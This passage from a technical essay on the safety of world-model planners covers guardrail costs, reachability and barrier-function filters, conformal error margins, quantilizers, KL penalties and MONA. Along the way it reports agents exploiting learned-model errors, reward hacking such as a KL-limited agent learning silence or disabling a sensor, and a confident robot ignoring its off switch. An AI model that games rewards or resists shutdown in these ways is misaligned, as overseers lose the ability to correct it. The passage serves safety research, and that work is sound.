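The same thing happens when the cost function is right and the world model is wrong. With $w$ at 100, the coffee robot should take the table route, at a cost of 15. If the model predicts a contact probability of 0.02 on the straight route instead of 0.30, that route appears to cost 10, and the robot takes it. If the model erred the other way and predicted 0.58, the robot would still go around the table and nobody would notice the error. Optimistic errors matter most because search picks the route with the lowest predicted cost.

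The simulated robot arms of Hegde and colleagues failed for this reason when their planner could search over any movements at all.

Ha and Schmidhuber saw the effect in more detail in *World Models*. They trained a small controller inside a network's predictions of the video game Doom, where the player has to dodge fireballs. The controller found ways of moving that stopped the predicted monsters from firing, or made fireballs vanish as they formed. When the predictions had little randomness, it survived an average of 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100 in the imagined game. In the real game it survived 193, slightly fewer than a player that moved at random. Making the predictions more random made the model's errors harder to exploit. The best setting gave 918 steps in the imagined game and 1,092 in the real one. The controller was a trained policy, not a planner, so training exploited the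 learned model's errors in the same way that search does.

### Leventov's altruism controller

Roman Leventov's *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form* (2023), which expands on his comments on Byrnes's essay, proposes adding a module called the Altruism Controller. The module records how much of each plan's appeal normally comes from altruistic drives and how much from self-interested ones, such as saving power. A robot that opens a cabinet to find a knife is mostly being practical, but its plan for the whole day should mostly serve people. If self-interest accounts for an unusually large share of a plan's appeal, the controller makes the agent reconsider at a higher level.

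This could catch a robot that ignores people in order to charge its battery, but not the heroin plan, whose score comes almost entirely from the kind drives. The controller uses the same faulty scores as the planner. It could also flag plans with unusually high kindness scores, but then it would sometimes stop the robot from doing something unusually kind.

Leventov also suggests extra critics, trained to judge whether a plan meets human standards in ethics, science and other disciplines. He admits that people don't agree on these standards, that a network may be unable to learn them, and that his design isn't provably safe. Byrnes replies that even if only one person's opinion counted, which would remove the disagreement, he would still have no idea what code to write. The critics would also be trained networks with the same weakness as the joy score, although if they make different mistakes,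 it is harder to find a bad plan that many of them rate highly.

### Objectives as laws

LeCun has often answered such worries by saying that people have shaped objectives for thousands of years. In the 2019 debate he argued that parents teach children how to behave, and that laws add terms to adults' objectives, such as the threat of punishment for theft. Laws also restrain corporations, which he regards as superhuman entities. He said machines should be easier to control because engineers can edit their objectives directly and add new terms when problems appear. This seems to conflict with his 2022 paper, which rules out external modification of the intrinsic cost, unless he meant modification by anyone other than the makers.

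LeCun cited Facebook's use of clicks as an example of an objective that people later corrected. Russell replied that a large company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people, something LeCun had said only stupid designers would do. Both points are fair. Correction worked because the system couldn't prevent it and the damage wasn't fatal, and instrumental convergence is a reason to doubt that both conditions will always hold.

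Law also differs from a fixed cost function. *Learning societal values from law as part of an AGI alignment strategy* points out that legislators can't predict every case, so much of the law consists of standards that people interpret when a case comes up. A judge can decide what "reasonable care" required in a particular kitchen. An intrinsic cost has to score every state without a judge, or use a trained network as one, which again raises the problem of unfamiliar cases. *Aligning Artificial Intelligence to the Law* (Boeglin, 2026) also advocates a law-first approach to alignment, so the comparison has supporters outside LeCun's circle.

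Corporations are an uncomfortable example for LeCun, who conceded in 2019 that control over corporations and governments occasionally fails and called that a more immediate existential threat than AI. Commenters under Mowshowitz's *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* (2023), which covers a later exchange between LeCun and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, point out that the East India companies took over parts of the world.

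### A language model as the judge

In 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model, a commenter on Byrnes's essay suggested that a language model might be able to supply the cost, since language models have learned a great deal about human values from text. Byrnes answered that he knew of no way to turn human text or video into a plausible version of the human brain's own intrinsic cost. He thinks that function would take hundreds of lines of pseudocode, or perhaps a few thousand, but that nobody knows what they are.

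A planner needs a judge that heavily penalises bad outcomes, but it may not need a copy of the brain's drives. A language model given a description of the heroin ward would very probably rate it as bad, which makes the model a much better judge than five questions about joy. A commenter under Mowshowitz's post objects that GPT-4's grasp of ethics was shallow and didn't control its behaviour, since users could bypass it by asking the model to write a story or pretend to be evil. The point about behaviour matters less for a judge, which only has to recognise bad outcomes.

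The harder problem is that the planner would search for outcomes the judge approves of. Someone would also have to translate the world model's predicted states into words, and the translation could leave out details such as the straps on the beds. The predictions themselves can be wrong. When the web agent WebDreamer simulated several steps ahead, its language model gave good ratings to events that would never happen.

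In 2019, LeCun made the related suggestion that an equally powerful AI could set the objectives, a bit like the discriminator in a generative adversarial network, which learns to tell real images from the fakes a generator produces. Bengio replied that training the generator against a fixed discriminator doesn't work, because the generator ends up producing one kind of output that the discriminator accepts. The discriminator has to keep learning from the latest fakes. A judge inside LeCun's intrinsic cost couldn't do that, because the intrinsic cost is fixed.

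### Learning the objective from preferences

People who can't write down an objective may still be able to say which of two outcomes they prefer. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) used such preferences to train a reward model for a planner in a car-racing video game. A reward is a cost with the sign reversed, so the planner looked for the highest total reward.

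They first trained a world model on 600 recorded drives. A person then drove inside the model's predictions for about five minutes, deliberately making some mistakes, and software cut these drives into short clips. For each pair of clips, the person said whether each one was safe and, if both were, which they preferred. Answering 500 of these questions took about 66 minutes. The reward model learned to predict the answers from

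$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A} + e^{R_B}}$$

where $R_A$ and $R_B$ are the total rewards that it gives the two clips.

The training target depended on the reason for the choice. If clip B was unsafe, training pushed the predicted probability that clip A is preferred towards 1. If clip A was merely better, the target was 0.75, which the model reaches when $R_A$ is about 1.1 higher than $R_B$. The probability can never reach 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips further apart. Kazantzidis and colleagues present a theorem that such a reward model puts safety first, but the proof concerns how training separates the rewards and doesn't guarantee safe driving.

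In ten test drives, the car slowed for bends and spent significantly less time on the grass than versions trained without reasons, but it earned fewer points than the best of those versions. All the training took place inside the world model, so the car never left the real track while learning, whereas a conventional reinforcement-learning agent spent about 50,000 training steps on the grass.

The method has the same weakness as Byrnes's joy score, on a small scale. The car still drove well when the researchers changed the colour of the grass or the road, but not when they changed both. They think the reward model had learned to associate grey with road and green with grass. The method also depended on accurate answers about danger. It still worked when 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips were random, but failed once more than 15% of the answers about unsafe clips were wrong. The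 planner only compared random but sensible sequences of actions, so the experiment is little evidence of how the reward model would hold up under a harder search.

### Inferring it from behaviour

In his 2022 paper, LeCun also mentions inverse reinforcement learning. An objective inferred from people's behaviour would become part of the critic. This avoids asking people questions, but behaviour often fits many objectives. If a volunteer carries the coffee around the table, the robot can conclude only that the penalty for a collision is between 21 and 600 seconds. Observing volunteers in other kitchens would narrow the range.

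To infer what people want, the robot also needs a good model of what they believe, because their beliefs can be wrong. Suppose a volunteer thinks a collision is as bad as a 100-second delay, but believes that the straight route has only a 5% chance of contact. To that volunteer, the straight route is as bad as a 13-second delay and the table route as bad as a 15-second delay, so they go straight. If the robot models the volunteer as knowing the true chance, which is 30%, it will infer that they consider a collision less bad than a 21-second delay.

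### Keeping the agent uncertain

Russell thinks it is a mistake to give a machine a fixed objective at all. In his alternative, which he and colleagues call an assistance game, the robot tries to achieve what a person wants but doesn't know exactly what that is. It learns from what the person says and does.

Suppose the robot could clear some papers off the counter to make room for the cup. It estimates a 60% chance that the person would welcome this, for a value of 10, and a 40% chance that the papers are in a careful order, for a value of −20. If it clears them without asking, the expected value is $0.6 \times 10 - 0.4 \times 20 = -2$. If it does nothing, the value is 0. If it announces the plan and the person stops it when the papers are in a careful order, the expected value is $0.6 \times 10 = 6$. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, because it learns something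 about the objective when a person uses the switch.

That reason weakens as the robot becomes more certain. If it is sure that clearing the papers is worth 10, and thinks the person would wrongly stop it one time in ten, letting them decide is worth only 9, so the robot does better by ignoring them. The method is therefore safe only if the robot is uncertain whenever it might be wrong. If its list of possible objectives leaves out the true one, more evidence can make it confident in a false one. Designers also have to decide whose wishes count when two people in the kitchen want different things.

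Bengio liked Russell's approach because an uncertain agent would choose cautious actions over ones that might hurt people. But the agent has to estimate its own uncertainty, usually with another trained network, and that estimate can be wrong too. A search for plans with good predicted outcomes and little apparent risk will tend to find plans the agent is wrongly confident about.

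## Constraining plans by their predicted outcomes

A planner can reject a plan before carrying it out because it has already predicted where the plan leads. LeCun bases his case for the safety of planners on this ability. In his slides for a Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), he called for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning".

His design adds guardrail objectives to the task objective. These are "immutable objective terms that ensure safety", and the planner applies them to every state it predicts along the way:

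$$\min_{a_1,\dots,a_T}\ C_{\text{task}}(\hat{s}_{T+1}) + \sum_{t=1}^{T} G(\hat{s}_{t+1})$$

Here $G$ is the guardrail cost. This would correct the fault in planners such as LeWorldModel's, which score only the final state. In a hierarchical planner, every level would have its own guardrails.

Fine-tuning changes a language model's weights during training so that unsafe answers become less likely, but the model doesn't test each answer against a written rule. A planner tests every candidate plan against such a rule before acting, and an engineer can change the rule without retraining the world model. This makes a robot safe only if the guardrail measures the right thing and the world model predicts it correctly. In slides from April 2026, LeCun made the claim more modestly, writing that guardrails "implement safety constraints".

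### Four kinds of guardrail

LeCun's formula treats a guardrail as an extra cost. Engineers also write safety rules in other ways:

| Guardrail | Formula | Rule for the coffee robot |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty | $\min_a\ C(a) + w\,p(a)$ | Touching the person counts as $w$ seconds of delay |
| Hard constraint | $\min_a\ C(a)$ subject to $d(\hat{s}_t) \ge 0.5$ for every $t$ | The predicted distance to the person never falls below half a metre |
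| Limit on probability | $\min_a\ C(a)$ subject to $p(a) \le \delta$ | The predicted chance of contact is at most $\delta$ |
| Safety filter | $a_{\text{prop}}$ if $V(f(s, a_{\text{prop}})) > \varepsilon$, otherwise $a_{\text{safe}}$ | A separate component brakes if the proposed movement leaves too little room to stop |

$C(a)$ is the time plan $a$ takes, $p(a)$ is its predicted chance of contact, and $d$ is the predicted distance to the person. The filter checks one proposed action at a time, and its $V$ measures the remaining safety margin.

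Even with a penalty on harm, the robot will risk harm whenever the alternatives score badly enough. At $w = 100$ the coffee robot normally goes around the table. Suppose somebody blocks that route and the person is going to stand at the counter for two minutes. Waiting now scores 120 and going straight scores 38, where lower is better, so the robot goes straight and takes a 30% chance of hitting someone.

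A limit on probability can't be outweighed like this. With a limit of 0.05, the robot waits the two minutes here but goes around the table in the original kitchen. With a limit of 0.005, it waits in both. A limit can also rule out every plan, so designers have to supply a fallback such as stopping, which is fine in a kitchen but dangerous on a motorway. Because the limit $\delta$ applies to each trip, even a small $\delta$ can allow a large total risk. A robot that makes 100 trips with a 0.01 chance of contact on each has a 63% chance of at least one contact.

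When the model predicts several possible futures, the planner in LeCun's slides can judge a plan by either the average or the worst of them. A worst-case planner would reject the table route because the person walks into the robot in one future out of a hundred. In a busy kitchen, it might reject every route for similar reasons and never deliver the coffee.

All of these rules depend on the model's prediction. If the model again predicts only a 0.02 chance of contact on the straight route when the real chance is 0.30, a limit of 0.05 would allow the plan, as would a penalty of 100 or a filter that used the same model.

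### States from which failure is unavoidable

Even with a perfect model, a guardrail that checks only whether the next state is a failure can act too late. Suppose the coffee robot is 25 cm behind the person and moving at 30 cm per step, and braking takes 10 cm per step off its speed. It hasn't touched anyone yet, but even if it brakes now, it will move 20 cm in the next step and 10 cm in the one after, which is 5 cm too far. If it had started braking at 35 cm, it would have stopped 5 cm short.

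Reachability analysis finds all the states from which failure can no longer be avoided. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, set out the method, which works as follows:

1. An expert defines failure with a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative in failed states. For the coffee robot, $\ell$ can be the distance to the person.
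2. A computer gives every state a value $V(s)$, the smallest margin the robot will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from then on. This value satisfies
$$V(s) = \min\{\ell(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\}$$
The computer can start with $V = \ell$ and apply the equation repeatedly until the values stop changing.
3. If $V(s)$ is negative, the robot will fail whatever it does. At 30 cm per step, $V$ is −5 at a distance of 25 cm and 5 at a distance of 35 cm.
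4. Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and checks its $V$. If $V$ is above a small threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter substitutes the action that leads to the highest $V$.

The exact calculation needs a grid covering every combination of the state variables' values. With 100 values for each variable, three variables make a million grid points and six make a trillion, so engineers can do this calculation only for simple systems.

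A control barrier function leads to a similar filter without this backward calculation. An engineer proposes a function $h(s)$ that is zero or positive in a set of safe states and negative outside it. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) defines a system as safe with respect to such a set if it never leaves the set once it has started inside. To make sure of this, the filter picks the permitted action closest to the proposed one:

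$$a^* = \arg\min_a \lVert a - a_{\text{prop}}\rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(f(s,a)) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(s)$$

The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how fast the margin may shrink. With $\gamma = 0.2$, a 50 cm margin can shrink to no less than 40 cm in one step. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes the trade-off between leaving the robot's motion unchanged until the last moment, with a high $\gamma$, and slowing it down early, with a low one.

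The difficulty is finding $h$. Distance to the person minus braking distance works, and in this example it gives the same numbers as $V$. Distance alone doesn't work, because at 25 cm and full speed no action can keep it positive. Nobody knows how to write a formula for $h$ for a robot arm handling a soft bag.

### Safety filters that work from camera images

Nakamura and colleagues applied reachability analysis in a learned representation space, to handle failures that people can recognise but can't describe in equations. Their robot arm had to pick up an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. They trained a world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movements, 150 of careful lifts and 150 of spills. They labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a classifier to detect spills from the model's representation. This classifier replaced $\ell$. They couldn't compute $V$ exactly,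 so they approximated it by reinforcement learning inside the world model's predictions, which let the robot learn to avoid spills without any more real ones.

To test this latent safety filter, the researchers deliberately trained a bad imitator. Its demonstrators had lifted a bag of Skittles by the closed end while the opening was sealed, so nothing fell out. With an open bag, the same movement pours the Skittles onto the table. The filter cut the number of runs with a spill from 11 of 15 to 4 of 15, and in three of those four only one Skittle fell out. A second imitator, trained on good demonstrations, spilled one Skittle in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't interfere with it.

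The filter also worked on Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed on classic and peanut M&M bags, which are stiffer. The world model had apparently learned only how one sort of bag moves. Nakamura and colleagues state that their method has no formal guarantee, because the world model, the classifier and the approximation of $V$ can all be wrong.

They also tested the filter in simulation on a robot that had to lift a block from between two others. Its policy had been trained with a penalty for knocking those blocks over, but still knocked them over in 36% of 50 runs. Adding the filter, which checks actions at decision time, lowered this to 20%, and the robot completed the task in the remaining 80%. This supports LeCun's view that checking predicted outcomes adds something that training alone doesn't. But in both experiments the filter was applied to a trained policy, and in the Skittles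 experiment also to a person steering the arm by remote control. This kind of guardrail requires a world model, but it can be added to a robot that doesn't plan.

The filter has to learn its rules in advance, and Nakamura and colleagues would have to recompute $V$ for each new rule. *AnySafe* (2025) avoids this recomputation by training the filter on many possible rules at once. A user then gives the filter a picture of what to avoid, and it treats states with a similar representation as failures.

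### Turning measured errors into a safety margin

Engineers can allow for a world model's errors if they know how large the errors usually are, which they can measure with a statistical method called conformal prediction. Suppose they test a model on 99 recorded movements that it wasn't trained on and rank the 99 errors by size. If the next movement comes from the same mix of situations, its error is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the list. The chance that it exceeds the 95th smallest recorded error is therefore at most 5%. If that recorded error is 15 cm and the robot has to stay 50 cm from people, the planner should accept only plans with a predicted distance of at least 65 cm.

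Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Proofs*, built a complete planner on this principle in June. Their world model is a modified LeWorldModel, and the planner handles errors in four stages:

1. It uses held-out recordings to bound the error of a single prediction. To keep the total chance of failure below $\delta$ over a plan of $T$ steps, it allows each step a chance of only $\delta/T$.
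2. It calculates how errors of that size could add up during the plan, taking into account that the robot will correct itself as it goes. The result is a "tube" of possible states around the predicted path.
3. It requires the whole tube to satisfy the safety rule. If $g(\hat{s}_t) \le 0$ means that a state is safe, the planner demands
$$g(\hat{s}_t) + \eta + \tau_t \le 0$$
where $\tau_t$ allows for the width of the tube and $\eta$ for mistakes by the classifier that recognises unsafe states.
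4. It keeps the tube within the region of representation space that the recordings cover.

Nath and colleagues prove that the robot stays inside the tube for the whole plan with probability at least $1-\delta$. The proof assumes that errors during use are exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that they come from the same mix of situations. It also assumes that the error bounds used in planning are large enough for the states the robot actually visits, and that the tube is calculated correctly.

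They tested the planner on three simulated tasks, with about 35 trials of each. A two-jointed arm had to keep one joint out of a forbidden range of angles, a gripper had to carry a cube without rising above 9 cm, and two arms had to move a rope over an obstacle. The table shows how often each method obeyed the rule:

| Method | Arm | Cube | Rope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with no safety rule | 0% | 0% | 54% |
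| Hard constraint, no margin for error | 100% | 25–31% | 69–78% |
| Latent safety filter | 100% | 0% | 37% |
| Hard constraint with conformal margins | 100% | 94% | 100% |

Without margins, the hard constraint fails in the same way as the coffee robot's, because its plans satisfy the rule only in the model's predictions. With margins, the planner also usually reached its goals, in 89% of rope trials and a higher share of trials on the other tasks. The latent safety filter performed poorly on two tasks, but Nath and colleagues built that version themselves, and its original developers might have achieved better results with it.

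The cube task also illustrates LeCun's claim. Because of the world model's training, the planner tended to lift the cube too high, and the new rule corrected this without retraining the model. However, the rule was a classifier trained on labelled images, so defining what was unsafe still depended on training.

The guarantee covers only one plan of five or ten steps, which is half a second of movement or less, and the chance of failure can build up each time the robot plans again. Nath and colleagues set the permitted failure level at 0.4 for the rope. Even if this applies to a whole plan, the guarantee is only a 60% chance of staying in the tube, far below the 100% they observed. Each plan took between 0.36 and 0.65 seconds to compute, too slow for a robot that acts 20 times a second. They ran a planner on real arms holding a rope, but without the safety rules.

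Exchangeability is the assumption least likely to hold, because a planner doesn't pick actions at random from the recordings. Search tends to favour plans whose predicted outcomes are better than the real ones, so the errors on chosen plans may be larger than the recorded errors, even in the same kitchen. Keeping the tube near familiar states reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, deal with changed conditions by measuring prediction errors while the robot is running. After each step, their filter compares the predicted representation with the one the encoder produces from the new camera image. If recent predictions have been poor, the filter widens its margin of error and evaluates each action by the worst state within that margin. In one test, a simulated car entered a slippery zone where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training.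 The new filter steered the car away from an obstacle in time, while with earlier filters the car hit it. One of those earlier filters treated disagreement among several models as a sign of danger, but the models had all been trained on the same recordings and made the same wrong prediction.

Their formula for adjusting the margin doesn't require exchangeability from one step to the next. But it controls only how often the error exceeds the margin over a long run, not when. The first large error can therefore cause a collision before the filter adjusts the margin.

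### Dangers missing from the representation

A margin can't make up for information that the encoder has discarded. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, tested this in a simulated maze where a planner steered a ball past a block that could be in any of several places. They made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, so that the same push was safe in one scene and caused a collision in the other. Although the block was visible in the images, a filter that used the planner's own representation didn't get both scenes right in any of the pairs, because the encoder had not kept information about the block. A filter that used a separate encoder, trained only on examples of safe and unsafe actions, got 86% of the pairs right.

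Both filters were calibrated with conformal prediction to accept about 2% of dangerous actions, and overall both did. But the filter on the planner's representation accepted 15.3% of the actions that were dangerous because of the block, compared with 2.9% for the filter with its own encoder. It also refused 30% of safe actions, compared with 16%. The planner reached 39% of its goals with the first filter and 72% with the second, which matched its rate without a filter.

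Adding the safety labels to the world model's training barely helped, and the resulting filter got only 10% of the pairs right. These results come from one maze and one world model. They suggest that a guardrail should process the camera images itself, whereas LeCun's diagram applies the guardrail costs to the planner's predicted states. Mootz and colleagues also note that their guarantee covers only the random actions in their recordings and has not yet been extended to actions proposed by a planner.

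### Dangers that sensors can't measure

Some dangers don't appear in an ordinary camera image. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) had a robot hold a pan of wax over a hotplate, with a filter that was supposed to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. The filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials with an infrared camera, but failed to lift it in 85% of trials with an ordinary camera.

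Kim and colleagues addressed this by using the infrared camera only in training, where a world model learned to predict infrared images from ordinary ones. The filter then lifted the pan every time with just the ordinary camera. It had learned that lifting cools the wax, but it still couldn't determine how hot the wax was, so it lifted the pan earlier than necessary and at widely varying temperatures.

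In a second task, the robot tipped an opaque bottle that might contain rice. The camera could show a spill only after it had happened. The camera-only model rated a spill as unlikely before more than half of the movements that caused one, while a model with a touch sensor made this mistake only once. Conformal calibration reduced spills to 14% of trials with a full bottle for both models. But the camera-only robot achieved this by refusing more often, allowing only 18% of tipping movements with an empty bottle, compared with 60% with the touch sensor.

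No sensor measures whether an agent is obeying a rule such as "do not deceive". An agent deceives someone when it leads them to believe something that the agent itself takes to be false. To enforce the rule, a planner would have to predict what its listener will believe and compare that with its own estimate of the truth. Checking the wording of a message isn't enough, because a true sentence can mislead and a false one can be an honest mistake. Sifakis (2026) argues more generally, in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, that an agent's trustworthiness depends partly on how it uses its knowledge to make decisions, which can't be determined from its behaviour alone. He adds that a world model can predict what might happen but can't establish which actions are acceptable.

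A planner could make deception easier to detect if its world model represented the listener's beliefs. An engineer could then run the same plan again with a simulated listener who knows the truth. If the plan worked only when the listener was misinformed, it would depend on deception, and the planner could reject it. A fine-tuned language model has no built-in step for this comparison, though developers could add one by having a second model predict the effect of each message.

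This advantage is still hypothetical, because the planners in these experiments represent blocks, ropes and bags, but not what people believe. The guardrail would need a classifier trained on labelled examples of deception, and the labellers would miss the deceptions that had fooled them. The planner would then search for messages that the classifier wrongly accepts. A language model has at least been trained on a lot of human writing about what counts as misleading, and fine-tuning can make honest answers more likely, though it can't guarantee them.

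Narrow cases are easier. For example, a coffee robot's makers could forbid it to report a delivery until its camera shows the cup on the table. A planner could enforce this rule as a hard constraint, but a few lines of ordinary code around a language model could also enforce it.

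## Limiting how hard and how far a planner optimises

A guardrail protects only against dangers that somebody has listed and the world model can predict. Designers can also weaken the search without changing the objective, making the planner less likely to find plans for which its objective or world model is badly wrong.

Imitation can limit a planner to actions that a trusted person might take. A person fetching coffee might walk straight past a colleague or go around the table, but would almost never disable the colleague to avoid being stopped. A planner limited in this way can't choose to disable the colleague, however well that plan scores.

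Some robot planners are already constrained in this way. For example, the one by Hegde and colleagues searches only over actions an imitation policy could produce. But the policy might produce some of those actions only once in a billion tries, and a hard enough search can still find them. A reliable constraint also has to limit how strongly the planner favours actions the policy rarely produces.

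### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a limit called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions, weighted by how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks them by the objective, keeps the best fraction $q$ and draws one of those at random. With $q = 0.01$, a robot could draw 1,000 actions from an imitation policy, keep the ten predicted to score best on the objective and pick one of them at random. Setting $q = 1$ gives plain imitation, and as $q$ approaches zero the method becomes a search for the best action a person might conceivably take.

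The safety guarantee takes two lines to derive. Inside the best fraction, the quantilizer chooses action $a$ with probability $D(a)/q$, and outside it with probability zero. (An action on the boundary falls in between.) So its probability $Q(a)$ is never more than $D(a)/q$. If $c(a) \ge 0$ is the expected harm from action $a$, then

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a)$$

The quantilizer's expected harm is at most $1/q$ times what the human baseline would cause. If a person doing the job has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster, then with $q = 0.01$ the quantilizer's chance is at most one in ten thousand. Unlike any guardrail, this bound holds even if nobody knows what the disaster is or can write a formula for $c$. Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a better expected score.

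The guarantee is weaker when the baseline produces flawed plans more often. In the earlier example, where one plan in 1,000 had an attractive flaw, a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ would choose a flawed plan at most 10% of the time, however many plans it compared. That is much better than a hard search, which would almost certainly choose a flawed plan, but 10% is still high.

Long sequences of actions weaken the bound. If the robot quantilizes each step separately, a particular sequence of $T$ actions can become up to $(1/q)^T$ times as likely as it is for a person. With $q = 0.01$ and three steps, that factor is a million, so a one-in-a-million disaster that takes three specific steps could become certain.

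Quantilizing whole plans restores the factor of $1/q$ but gives up much of the benefit. Suppose a person makes an excellent choice one time in ten. A plan with twenty excellent choices in a row then has probability $10^{-20}$ under $D$, and a quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ will choose it with probability at most $10^{-18}$.

The problem is milder if the harms of separate decisions add up. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* makes an assumption of this sort to extend quantilizing to many-step problems, and gives a polynomial-time algorithm. But some harm comes only from a combination of steps. A robot might put each of several boxes in a reasonable place, yet together they could block a fire exit.

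MIRI notes that quantilizers are also weak where ordinary human actions tend to be very good or very bad. For example, the benefits of a surgeon's normal work outweigh its serious risks, but a quantilizer might multiply the risks by 100 without multiplying the benefits.

*How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilization in three games with deliberately flawed rewards. In one, a simulated one-legged robot had to hop forward, but its reward measured how far it leaned. An agent trained only on that reward leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers were networks trained to copy only the best-scoring fraction of human recordings, and they beat the reward-trained agents in all three games.

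Their results against plain imitation were less impressive. The strictest quantilizer, with $q = 0.01$, did much better than imitation at hopping, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games, including pinball, the only one where the theoretical guarantee applied. A shortage of data may be part of the reason, since Carey had 380 recorded pinball games and the best quarter of them is only 95.

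### Penalising drift from a base model

Developers commonly use a related leash when they train language models by reinforcement learning. They start from a base model that has learned to imitate human text, $\pi_0$, and adjust the new policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\text{average reward} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_a \pi(a)\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}$$

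The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has drifted from the base model, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this penalty. If the base model gives an answer a probability of 0.01 and training makes that answer certain, the divergence is $\ln 100$, or about 4.6 nats. If the base model would never give an answer, any chance that the new policy gives it makes the penalty infinite.

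A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ also has a KL divergence of at most 4.6 nats from the base model, but a KL limit of 4.6 nats is a weaker safeguard because it limits only the average log-ratio between the policy's probabilities and the base model's. A policy could give a 10% chance to an action that the base model takes once in $10^{20}$ tries and still have a KL divergence of only about 4.3 nats. The quantilizer could raise that action's probability to at most $10^{-18}$.

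*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a deeper problem, which is that the base model is a learned approximation of people. Training keeps it from giving too little probability to things people do, but does not stop it from giving some probability to things they would never do. Suppose a person never presses a certain button and the base model gives pressing it a 1% chance. A policy identical to the base model has a KL penalty of zero, yet its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

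Their theorem shows how a reward-seeking agent could exploit this gap. It assumes an ideal imitator that considers every possible program that could have produced the human data, and favours shorter ones. The argument runs as follows:

1. One candidate program is "act like this person". Another is "act like this person until the first time you see a green ceiling, then do whatever earns the most reward".
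2. Until a green ceiling appears, both programs make the same predictions, so no amount of earlier data can tell them apart.
3. The second program is longer by some number of bits, $\Delta$, so the imitator trusts it less by a factor of $2^\Delta$. It cannot rule it out.
4. When the ceiling appears, the agent can switch to the reward-seeking behaviour for a total penalty of at most about $\Delta$ bits. If $\Delta$ is 20, that is 14 nats.

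This penalty applies only once, however long the agent goes on acting. More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened before, and Cohen and colleagues prove that these run out extraordinarily slowly. A quantilizer has the same weakness if its $D$ is a learned imitator, because its harm is then bounded relative to the imitator's rather than a person's.

To see whether anything similar happens in a real network, they trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, was the base model and also wrote the student's lines. The agent's reward depended on how positive the student's replies sounded, and it had a fixed KL budget for the whole conversation.

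With a budget of 20 nats, the agent playing the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply counted as neutral, which earned half marks. The agent used much of its budget on the first few silences, and continuing the pattern used almost none. With 10 nats it did the same less consistently. Ten nats corresponds to an event with odds of about one in 22,000, and the researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. GPT-3.5 rated the untrained base model's transcripts above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time.

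The experiment confirms only part of the argument. It shows that an agent can easily push an imitator into a simple behaviour that people wouldn't show, though the behaviour here, a teacher staying silent, is not catastrophic. It doesn't show that the most rewarding behaviour is generally simple, as the theorem requires, and no real network is an ideal imitator.

The proposed repair is a pessimistic imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives:

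| Action | Model A | Model B | Model C | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight past the person | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Around the table | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Wait | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.18 |

The last column adds up to 0.78, and the remaining 0.22 is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. If one of the models is correct, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would, so an agent that stays close to the imitator is at least as close to the person. The agent asks for help less often as it gains experience. However, nobody knows how to compute this imitator for a real language model. A few separately trained networks might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on that where a mistake could be catastrophic.

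### Optimising one step at a time

A KL penalty measures how unusual a behaviour is, not how dangerous it is or how hard it would be for people to supervise. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind make this criticism in *MONA* (2025) and propose limiting how far ahead the agent optimises. They designed their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, to stop multi-step reward hacking, such as disabling a sensor now to collect undeserved reward later.

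Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits it only with

$$r_t + A(s_t, a_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the immediate reward and $A$ is the approval of an overseer, who may be a person or another model. The overseer judges how useful the action will be later without seeing what it actually leads to. In a planner, $A$ would take the place of the critic. A critic learns from what happened afterwards, so it can learn that disabling the sensor pays off. An overseer approves the action only if it looks like a good idea beforehand.

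Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments:

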